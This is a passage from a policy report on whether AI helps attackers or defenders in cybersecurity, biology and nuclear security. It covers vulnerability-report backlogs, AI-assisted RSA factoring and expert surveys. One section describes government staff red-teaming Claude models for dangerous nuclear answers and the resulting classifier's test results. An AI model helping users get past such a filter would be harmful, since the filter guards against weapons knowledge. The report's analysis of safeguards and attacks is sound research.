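The evidence mostly doesn't support Garrity's further criticism that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. He based it on the rise in duplicates listed in the ledger, from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Those entries show that Claude keeps finding the same flaws, which would help defenders if attackers used similar tools, but they do not show that anyone else found them. Better evidence that others find the same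 flaws is that maintainers had patched 18 of them before Anthropic reported them.

VulnCheck and Anthropic both have something to gain. VulnCheck advertises its products at the end of its critique, and Anthropic sells the model whose success it is measuring. Anthropic also decides what counts as a finding, a duplicate and a repair, although outsiders can check some of the entries. Cornelißen, who compared the two sets of figures line by line, runs a small scanning service himself. He reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of the service's 120 findings, and he credits this to checking every finding before sending it.

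Two of the 442 flaws were exploited. This could mean that the discoveries are of little use to attackers, as Garrity argues, but it could equally mean that patches arrived in time. Attackers exploit few published flaws in any case. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added 246 flaws to its catalog of exploited flaws in the first nine months of 2026, while VulnCheck had counted 93,450 flaws published that year by early November.

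### Why repair is slower than discovery

An AI system can search thousands of programs at once, but several people have to handle each finding. Someone at Anthropic or one of six outside firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes a report. A maintainer then decides whether the report is right, writes a patch that doesn't break anything else, and releases it.

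According to the dashboard, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid by November, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report. Another 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, about 71% of those sent by either route, and patched 629 flaws.

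More money for searching would not shorten these queues. In October, Anthropic wrote that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It responded with a scanner that lets open-source maintainers request a search of their own software and sort the results themselves. This removes Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to maintainers, who know the software best but often have the least time. By then, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. In November the dashboard showed only 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Roughly a third of the unchecked reports therefore seem to have been repeats or mistakes, and maintainers may have had to read them to find that out.

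In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic has sent an average of about seven or eight reports to each affected project. If all of those reports were serious, a small team that could handle only one at a time would need about 15 weeks, which is longer than the usual 90 days before the details become public. The real reports vary in seriousness, and some projects received far more than others.

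The curl project stopped accepting private reports of minor and moderate flaws on October 26, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. People now have to report these flaws publicly. This saves the developers time but lets attackers read about the flaws as soon as the developers do.

In the earlier model in which defenders repair only some of the flaws they find, easier discovery keeps helping attackers if defenders patch no more than half. Open-source maintainers had patched an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The comparison is harsh on maintainers, because many reports were recent, some were wrong, and maintainers may sensibly ignore minor flaws. It also ignores that few attackers have had a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Even so, an eighth is so far below half that open-source software is probably still in the phase where faster discovery helps attackers.

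Installing patches takes longer still. Even flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Companies hesitate partly because a patch can cause an outage. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker loses little when an attack fails, while a patch that disables a company's remote access does the damage the defender was trying to prevent. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore thinks a person has to approve each such action, which limits how much of the work AI can speed up.

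The remaining options are to pay for more human time or to reduce the need for it. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund in August to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can help write patches but can't be used to pay volunteers. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, wants more support for organizations that already assist maintainers. It found that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 ledger entries after two months, and it wants AI companies to publish more about their experiments on open-source software. More details would help researchers judge the project, but revealing them before the patches exist would also help attackers.

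### Have attacks increased?

Attacks did not obviously rise during the summer of 2026. They should have risen if AI had given attackers a large advantage as soon as it became good at finding flaws. Martin wrote on September 22 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

There were several possible reasons. Defenders may have used their head start to patch many flaws before attackers could find them. Attackers may also have needed time to get capable tools and learn to use them. Spies try to stay hidden, and victims may not notice them for months. Finally, a lack of software flaws may not have been what limited attackers. Many break-ins start with a stolen password or a convincing phone call, which a patch doesn't prevent.

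Later reports make delay look more likely than it did in September. In a Reuters survey published at the end of November, most of the 16 companies, which respond to break-ins, sell technology or insure against attacks, reported sharp increases in breaches in October, a month people in the industry call "Black October". Many put the rise between 30% and 100%, compared with October 2025 or the rest of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The chief executive of Sygnia, an Israeli company, said it turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. Thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the same day. A week earlier, European governments had taken websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on.

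The survey is the best evidence so far that attackers have gained, but it measures how busy the companies were. A victim that one company turns away will call others, so requests for help can rise faster than break-ins. Frightening news also leads people to investigate things they would otherwise have ignored. For example, the cloud security company Wiz reported that requests to investigate *suspected* breaches had tripled. All of these companies benefit when customers are worried. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) also reports that not every company agreed that it was overwhelmed.

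Other records point in different directions. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, collected several of them:

| Record | Period in 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that CISA added to its catalog of exploited ones | January to September | 246, against 245 in all of 2025 |
| Organizations named on criminals' leak sites | January to September | Up about 40% |
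| Attempted attacks on the average organization | October | Up 32% |
| Distinct data breaches in public US records | January to June | Down about 10% |

The first row implies that CISA was adding exploited flaws about a third faster than in 2025. The number of published flaws grew far more, from roughly 48,000 in all of 2025 to 93,450 by early November 2026. If attackers were turning AI's discoveries into attacks as quickly as researchers were publishing them, CISA's catalog should have grown much more. However, CISA lists only the exploited flaws it knows about, so it would miss a successful secret attack.

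Criminals use the leak sites to name organizations they have blackmailed, usually by locking their files or stealing data. The number of organizations named shows the clearest increase in the table, because one source counted them the same way in both years. The count omits most victims who pay. The number of attempted attacks is a weaker measure, because many are automated scans that find no way in.

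The fall in breaches may come from poor records. Only 21 US states publish the reports they receive, and about a third of the reports contain too little information to identify the cause. An attack on the education platform Canvas, which more than 8,000 institutions use, led to only 15 official filings. The data also stop in June, before October's reported surge.

These records also can't show how much of any increase is due to AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* described a report in October that connects AI to most ransomware attacks, but a link could be anything from a better-written email to an automated break-in, and many of those attacks might have succeeded without AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, concludes that AI has mainly increased the reach and impact of traditional attacks. In one of its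 examples, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services in February to get into devices protected only by weak passwords. A November attack on FIFA, the world football body, appears to have relied on someone impersonating an employee.

Failures with other causes are easy to blame on attackers. Hospitals, airlines and banks in the United States had disruptions in mid-November. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) attributed them to a mixture of attacks, software bugs and maintenance failures, with no common campaign behind them.

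Together, the records suggest that attacks rose in the second half of 2026, most clearly in blackmail and in October. This rise is consistent with the early phase of offensive-then-defensive scaling, but cheaper impersonation could also explain much of it. If so, a large part of the problem would remain even if every software flaw were patched.

### When the weakness is in encryption

A patch can remove a software flaw without changing what the program does for its users. A weakness in an encryption method is harder to fix, because everyone has to switch to another method that the computers at both ends support. Some devices can't be updated, so their owners must replace them. Switching also doesn't protect messages that an attacker recorded earlier and can now read.

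Replacing a flawed cryptographic method can take decades. SHA-1 reduces a file to a short fingerprint that people use to check that nobody has altered the file. Researchers found a weakness in it in 2005 and produced two different files with the same fingerprint in 2017. The US standards agency plans to retire it fully at the end of 2030. Many defenders needed more than the twelve years between the warning and the first practical demonstration, an interval that AI could shorten.

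In other respects, encryption favors defenders more than almost any other field. RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into the two prime numbers that produce it. Doubling the length of this number, known as the key length, from 1,024 to 2,048 bits increases the user's work about eightfold but, by standard estimates, increases the attacker's work about four billion times. More computing power for both sides therefore helps the defender, who can always choose a longer key. The danger comes from mathematical discoveries that make attacks much easier at every key length, and from old keys that nobody has replaced.

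Researchers measure progress in breaking RSA by factoring published challenge numbers, which don't protect any real data. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19, both with the help of AI agents. Weis said that many organizations with large collections of AI chips could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

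US standards have barred most new uses of 1,024-bit keys since the end of 2013, so careful organizations replaced them long ago. The records matter to organizations that kept old equipment because they assumed nobody could afford to attack it. A public record warns them without giving attackers anyone's key.

Google DeepMind's results in November concern the same old 1,024-bit RSA keys. Its AI agents, guided by human experts, took only weeks to find two weaknesses, as Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One affects older protections for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program. The other affects the cost of attacking many such keys together. If the cost per key falls, owners of unimportant devices can no longer assume that attackers will ignore them. Both weaknesses have the same remedy,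 which standards bodies have recommended for more than a decade.

AI can also show that a suspected flaw is probably absent. The NSA supplied unexplained numbers for an American encryption standard adopted in 2000, and some people had long suspected that it had hidden a backdoor in them. In October, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) described how an internal model had worked out in under half an hour that the numbers came from an ordinary random number generator, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result. The finding did not help attackers or require defenders to replace anything.

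### Whether to slow cryptographic research

A more serious case followed within weeks, when The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Digg summarized the article in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

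On December 5, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Three days earlier, Anthropic had published a joint statement on the transition to post-quantum cryptography, listed in its *Security* announcements. Post-quantum methods are designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could break RSA.

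The move to post-quantum encryption had begun before the recent discoveries. The US standards agency published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 and proposed to end the use of RSA and similar methods by 2035. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in late 2025 that post-quantum encryption already protected most human visits through its network. Web traffic moved quickly because a few companies control the browsers and servers and could make the change without users having to do anything. Bank terminals, factory equipment and satellites will take much longer.

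The argument for a pause rests on the systems that take longest to fix. If a weakness affects a method used by millions of devices that take ten years to replace, even a secret discovery is dangerous, because a spy could steal it or a dishonest employee could sell it. The fewer people who know about it, the smaller this risk. Pausing the research also gives defenders time to deal with the old weaknesses before researchers find more.

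Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, disagrees. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The reported request went to two American companies and would not bind researchers elsewhere. Defenders who stopped looking for flaws would learn of them after others had found them.

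Another reason to continue is that defenders need to test the replacements. In 2022, two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, in about an hour. The attack harmed almost no one because few people had started using SIKE. If the researchers had held back, the weakness might have emerged after SIKE was in millions of products.

As in the 1970s, the NSA also has an interest in reading foreign messages. A weakness known only to the NSA and a few companies could be useful to it as an attacker, so its advice to keep such a weakness secret is not neutral, even if the advice is right. But it knows more than outsiders do about which old systems governments and armies still depend on.

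As with earlier decisions to publish or withhold research, much depends on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. If finding them takes models that nobody else will have for several years, withholding the discoveries could cover much of the transition. The public record suggests a much shorter head start, because three companies produced the autumn's RSA results within about two months. But those results concerned keys that experts already considered weak, and others might find it much harder to repeat a break of a method that experts still trust.

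Restricting the findings while continuing the research is a compromise between these positions, much like reporting software flaws privately. But for a widely used encryption method, the people who need to act include standards agencies, browser makers, banks and equipment manufacturers in many countries, and the companies can't tell them all in confidence. Until the companies publish more, outside cryptographers also can't check that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat.

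## Expert assessments of biology and cybersecurity

Trials and field records leave large gaps, so governments that can't wait for better evidence ask experts. Nobody can test how a country would cope with a deliberate epidemic, and the record of attacks since AI became good at finding software flaws covers only a few months.

### How experts reach a judgment

The simplest method is a literature review, in which a researcher collects the published arguments and judges each one, as Lohn did for cyber conflict. A review can show which considerations matter, but it depends on the quality of the literature. Peppin and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI and biological risk and found it at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods.

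Workshops can include people who seldom publish, such as officials and company staff. For RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026), 22 people worked in small teams over two days in Washington in January. Participants can challenge one another directly, but the organizers choose who comes, and junior people may defer to senior ones.

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent such deference. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. This convergence does not prove that the estimates became more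 accurate. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that answers can drift toward an average and lose the conditions that experts attached to them.

Forecasting surveys ask for probabilities, so researchers can later check some of the answers. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most experts did not expect AI to do so before 2030, but an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025. The experts' risk estimates are harder to check than their forecasts of AI progress.

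### Five asymmetries in biology

In August 2025, Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND identified five broad differences between the positions of biological attackers and defenders. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary by Stephen Turner, describes them:

| Difference | Side it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers | Disease multiplies after a release, while defenders must test, approve, make and distribute vaccines |
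| Cost | Attackers | Causing harm can be cheap, while protecting a whole population costs billions and never ends |
| Range of threats | Attackers | More than 1,500 known pathogens infect people, and an attacker needs only one |
| Tolerance for failure | Attackers | Attackers can try again, while one missed threat could cause a catastrophe |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defenders | Governments, companies and universities have more money and can work openly |

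RAND's team concluded that biology currently favors attackers. The report is not mainly about AI, so the effect of AI on each difference is inferred from other evidence.

AI may help defenders respond to an outbreak sooner, though it can't slow the spread of the disease. If cases double every five days, noticing the outbreak 15 days earlier leaves an eighth as many cases when the response begins. Faster vaccine design saves less time, because trials and manufacturing take most of it. AI could therefore slightly narrow the gap between the speed of the disease and the speed of the response, provided that governments pay for monitoring and test vaccines in advance. This would help against any attacker, since the gap opens only after a pathogen is released.

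The cost gap will probably widen for small groups, which could use AI in place of some of the specialists they can't hire, while states can already pay for specialists. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI assistance can improve much faster than anyone can build physical defenses. However, RAND compares the cost of one attack with the cost of protecting everyone, and the defender's spending also protects against natural outbreaks. The attacker's costs are also easy to understate, since the Soviet program and Aum Shinrikyo both spent heavily for poor results.

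According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in an expert workshop thought that general AI models could help a wider range of people cause harm, while specialized biological tools might increase the harm that skilled people could do. The specialized tools matter mainly for states and well-equipped groups, because someone who can barely follow a standard procedure gains little from a new design. Measures that work against many diseases, such as cleaner air, would help defenders, but most of them do not need AI.

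Attackers and defenders look less unequal in their tolerance for failure than RAND's description suggests. A failed attempt can waste an attacker's money and time and expose their plans, and occasional police attention led Aum to shelve its work several times. Defenders can survive the failure of one measure if they have others. If three independent defenses would each stop 70% of attacks, fewer than 3% would get past all of them. Real defenses are less independent, since a country that neglects one often neglects the rest. AI advice that helped people correct their mistakes would still make repeated attempts easier, mostly for groups with enough training to use it.

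Of the defenders' advantages, AI most clearly threatens their greater access to tools and knowledge. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*, from July 2026, warns that AI shortens the time needed for work that once took years of specialized expertise and costly laboratories. The evidence that AI helps novices is weaker, since it did not measurably help them finish the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. States gain little access that they did not already have, which leaves small groups of trained people as the most likely to benefit.

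The five differences are not equally important, so a count of four against one overstates the attackers' advantage. Access largely decides whether someone can attack at all, while speed and the range of threats matter mostly once someone can. This may be why biological attacks have been rare even though the field seems to favor attackers heavily. Motive is another reason. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that very few people have had both the ability and the intention to make biological weapons, and that those who understood the dangers best were generally the least likely to use them. AI could weaken this protection by giving some of that ability to people without the experts' inhibitions.

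Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also sees an asymmetry in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense, according to *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*.

### What experts thought AI could not do

Two other RAND studies from 2025 examine how long the defenders' advantage in access might last. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) asked experts how mature eight biological technologies were and how soon they would spread. Maturity matters because a small group can do little with a technique that works only in a leading laboratory, but may be able to use a cheap commercial product. The study mainly demonstrates a way to track changes in maturity and spread, and does not estimate the chance of an attack.

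The other study, RAND's *Understanding the Theoretical Limits of AI-Enabled Pathogen Design*, used the Delphi method to survey specialists. They expected that in the near term AI would assist skilled scientists but not design a new pathogen by itself. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the AI tools of the time, and found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of specialized biological tools.

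The 2025 panels' judgments are becoming dated. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), RAND researcher Steph Guerra writes that scientists have since shown that AI can be used to produce new viruses. She thinks there is still time to build layers of defense before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. A RAND report from August, covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), sets out nine ways to reduce the risk, which the report describes as potentially catastrophic but manageable. The panels may still be right that AI can't replace skilled people, but their conclusions should not reassure anyone about models released since.

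### Attackers first, defenders perhaps later

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*. In it, Bliss, England and Vigna (2026) expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Attackers can use it to find flaws, write attack code and deceive people faster and in fewer steps. Defenders also have to coordinate teams, check alerts and change systems that others depend on, and this work is harder to speed up.

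Bliss and colleagues think AI could eventually give defenders a lasting advantage. Most organizations now check their security from time to time, but with AI they could continuously search for flaws, install patches, look for intruders and respond to them. Defenders could make more use of such a system than attackers because only they can see the whole of their own networks. The advantage depends on sustained investment and coordination.

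Bliss and colleagues call the transition the challenge of the next several years but give no dates, so their forecast would be hard to disprove. The rise in attacks that companies reported in October fits the first half of the forecast. The second half describes what defenders could do if they paid for it. The three authors are responsible for the content, which is not a formal verdict of the National Academies, and the reviewers were not asked to endorse it.

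Some specialists think the alarm about speed is misplaced. One is Marcus Hutchins, who wrote MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) and stopped the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which a program locked files and demanded payment. WannaCry spread between networks without human help, long before today's AI, and reached an estimated 3 million to 16 million computers. It locked files on only a couple of hundred thousand because Hutchins activated a switch that disabled it.

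Withers (2025) notes in *Tipping the Scales* that the most sophisticated cyberattacks can take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, even if the final stage runs at machine speed. AI could shorten this preparation, which is where Bliss and colleagues expect attackers to gain.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts a temporary advantage for attackers, which it attributes to slow adoption of AI by defenders who focus on complying with rules. It expects the largest organizations to gain most from automated defense. If so, attackers will lose their advantage sooner against a bank than against a small town's government.

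### Whether defenders can let AI act

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that attackers have an advantage because AI works best when it can tell whether it has succeeded. An attacker's program either gets in or doesn't, but a defender often has no such signal, since a quiet network may contain an unnoticed intruder. This uncertainty adds to the risk of disrupting live systems, so he wants a person to approve each defensive action. Martin reports that Chismon borrowed a maxim from software security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

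In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with no attacker involved, a strong example of what Chismon fears.

His argument applies less well to repairing software than to running a network. A programmer can test whether a known attack still works after a patch, and formal verification gives an even clearer signal. Attackers don't always have a clear signal either. Withers points out that a machine can't easily judge whether one step of a long intrusion has brought it closer to its goal. AI models have since completed long attacks on simulated networks, so this difficulty has held them back less than seemed likely in 2025.

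Chismon's own agency is more hopeful. In July it described Cyber Shield, a planned national system in which AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human involvement, according to Computer Weekly. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the same agency, describes how AI could help defenders strengthen systems and detect threats. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that within five years AI agents would both attack and defend with few people involved.

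Chismon does not rule this out, but he considers safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem and wants organizations to begin with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports. His agency suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, an AI system might isolate one employee's laptop without asking but need permission to disconnect a hospital's records. The disagreement is mostly about how soon organizations can trust AI with larger decisions.

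### An outcome that depends on choices

Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in September 2025 that AI had so far helped cyber defenders on balance, because it let them monitor huge networks and respond quickly. But he described three things that could reverse this: the rising cost of running the best models, the automation of whole attacks, and AI's unreliability, which attackers can tolerate more easily than defenders.

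If a thorough AI search of one program costs $10,000, a company that uses 500 programs would have to spend $5 million to search them all, while an attacker might need to search only one. Ordinary security software avoids this problem because running it on one more machine costs almost nothing.

One reply is that many companies use the same programs, so one search and one patch can serve thousands of them. Another is that, by Withers's own account, the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year. But an attacker who pays for the newest model can still search more deeply than a defender who relies on last year's, and shared searching does little for software that a company wrote for its own use.

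Withers called a fully autonomous hacker speculative in 2025. By late 2026, AI models were breaking into AISI's hardened test network from start to finish, though no humans were defending it. One of the three developments has therefore partly arrived, making the defenders' advantage he described less secure.

Withers says the outcome is not fixed, and he names conditions that others can check. His claim fits what happened to Glasswing's findings, where companies repaired their own code far faster than volunteers did. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, also thinks the balance can hold with sustained effort and sensible policy over many years. He told Computer Weekly that he worried most about powerful tools reaching new attackers.

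### Where the two fields differ

Defense is slow in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, much of the delay comes from waiting to see whether a vaccine is safe and works in people, while in cybersecurity most of it comes from organizations having to check, approve and install a patch. Money and better management can shorten those steps more easily than they can shorten a safety trial, so cyber defenders have more room to speed up.

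Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat self-replication as a major difference between biological attacks and cyberattacks, because a pathogen released once could spread through a whole population and kill millions. Computer worms such as WannaCry also copy themselves, but they can infect only connected machines that have an exploitable flaw, and most cyberattacks cause mainly economic harm. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which began in Ukraine, did more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. Cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids can also kill people, but no recorded cyberattack has caused deaths on the scale of a pandemic.

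A company with good backups can often restore its files within days or weeks of a cyberattack, but it can't make stolen data secret again. Deaths from an outbreak can't be undone, and a disease that becomes established may circulate for decades. Defenders therefore have much more reason to act before the first failure in biology than in cybersecurity, where they can recover from some failures and learn from them.

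A finished patch costs almost nothing to copy, while each dose of a vaccine has to be made and delivered. But vaccinated people may also protect others by not passing on the disease, so high vaccination rates can stop an outbreak even when some people remain unvaccinated. Widespread patching can slow a worm in the same way, but it does little for an unpatched hospital that a criminal has chosen as a target.

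The two fields also differ in who attacks and who pays for defense. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that stolen money and ransoms fund a large criminal industry in cyberspace, which has no biological equivalent. Companies pay for some cybersecurity because they are the victims of cyberattacks. The harm from a biological attack falls on the public, so companies have much less reason to pay for protection against it. AI is therefore likely to lead to many more cyberattacks before it leads to a biological one, and biological defense depends more on governments.

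### Experts who share their evidence

The assessments agree partly because they use the same evidence. In 2025, the National Academies observed that most assessments of AI's biological risks concerned general chatbots, and cited three studies. Two were the RAND and OpenAI planning exercises, which used models that are now more than three years old, and the third was an exercise with students. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that AI models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, a phrase OpenAI had used about its own models in February 2025, so the two warnings count as one assessment.

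The same people also appear repeatedly. Aveggio worked on RAND's list of asymmetries, its Delphi study and the report of its January workshop. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* acknowledges an author of the RAND planning exercise, the Delphi study's lead author, and both Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Roger Brent, who disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. Consulting both sides is good practice, but the field is small enough that a new panel will often include people who shaped the previous one.

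Cybersecurity has more specialists and more public data than biology, but its assessments also involve some of the same people. Withers thanks Lohn for comments. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who advised Bliss and colleagues, is also an author of the 2025 study by Guo, Potter and others that expected attackers to gain first. The agreement among these assessments still provides some support, since experts could have read the same evidence and disagreed, but less than several independent studies would. Del Castello and Willis recommend that future studies using their method consult a broader variety of experts.

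## Strategic analysis of AI and nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers studying AI and nuclear weapons have no trials or field records and rely on strategic analysis, simulations and official studies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes an exercise in which more than 60 officials, technical experts and others discussed a scenario about AI in nuclear command systems. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading AI models made the decisions in simulated nuclear crises. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the US State Department, found that AI could raise or lower nuclear risk.

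Exercises like these can reveal a dangerous sequence of events that nobody had thought of, but they can't show how likely it is. A player who orders a simulated launch loses nothing, and an AI model's choices in a game are weak evidence of what a president would do.

AI could help a new government or group get nuclear weapons, or it could upset the balance among the nine states that already have them.

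### Getting a weapon

Access to fissile material limited past nuclear programs, and experts think it still does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security specialists in 2025. According to its report *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), an attacker's main bottleneck is getting high-quality nuclear material, and hazardous knowledge matters less. Physical barriers and mature security systems also protect the nuclear field better than they protect biology or cybersecurity.

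The specialists worried most about theft of nuclear material or sabotage of a plant. They thought AI was more likely to speed up these existing threats than to create new ones, so strengthening the sites' physical and computer security might do more good than focusing on the knowledge in AI models. Part of the nuclear risk from AI therefore depends on the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

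Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects AI to speed up weapon design mainly for countries with extensive data from past tests. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he concludes that AI is unlikely to change the spread of nuclear weapons without such data. He sees China as a possible exception. It has the money and computers but fewer test results, and it already has nuclear weapons.

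OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) placed biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks in its most closely tracked categories and nuclear risk in a lower category for areas that need more research. The lower category does not mean the danger is negligible. The Frontier Model Forum's workshops set weapons development aside, partly because so much of the relevant information is secret. A discovery that made fissile material much easier to produce would also undermine the case for ranking nuclear risk lower.

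### A filter for nuclear questions

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). NNSA staff had spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that it could be shared outside the classified system. Anthropic used the list to build the filter, an AI classifier that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones.

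The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on hundreds of invented prompts. Anthropic reports that the filter caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those percentages imply that only about a quarter of the test prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a filter that wrongly flagged 3% of such conversations would have had a 9% chance of making no such mistakes. The test was therefore too small to show that false alarms would be rare in ordinary use. When Anthropic applied the filter to some real conversations, the filter flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them.

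The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But it restricts access to knowledge, which is the weaker barrier, and it covers only one company's models. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it.

### Why hidden weapons keep the peace

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If enough of a country's weapons would survive, attacking it would be suicidal. Countries protect their weapons by putting them in hardened silos, on submarines or on mobile trucks.

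In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the systems that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

Missile defense can make a first strike more tempting, even though it looks defensive. Suppose a country has 30 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying an incoming missile, and its rival has 300 single-warhead missiles. If the rival fires all 300, the interceptors stop 24 on average and 276 get through. But if the country strikes first and destroys 90% of the rival's missiles, only 30 remain. The interceptors can then stop 24 of them, leaving 6. The interceptors do little against a full attack, so they protect the country mainly if it strikes first.

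When a country builds missile interceptors, its rival can't be sure they are only for protection, so it may build more missiles or plan to launch at the first warning of an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces several agreements, including this one, to instability in the two countries' deterrence policies.

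Six warheads could still kill millions of people, and strategists disagree about whether a leader would accept that. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who was interviewed with Lalwani, said most academics think a first strike is pointless if it leaves even a tenth of the rival's weapons. But US policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as important. If that difference matters, AI could weaken deterrence without making a first strike perfect.

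### Could AI make missile defense affordable?

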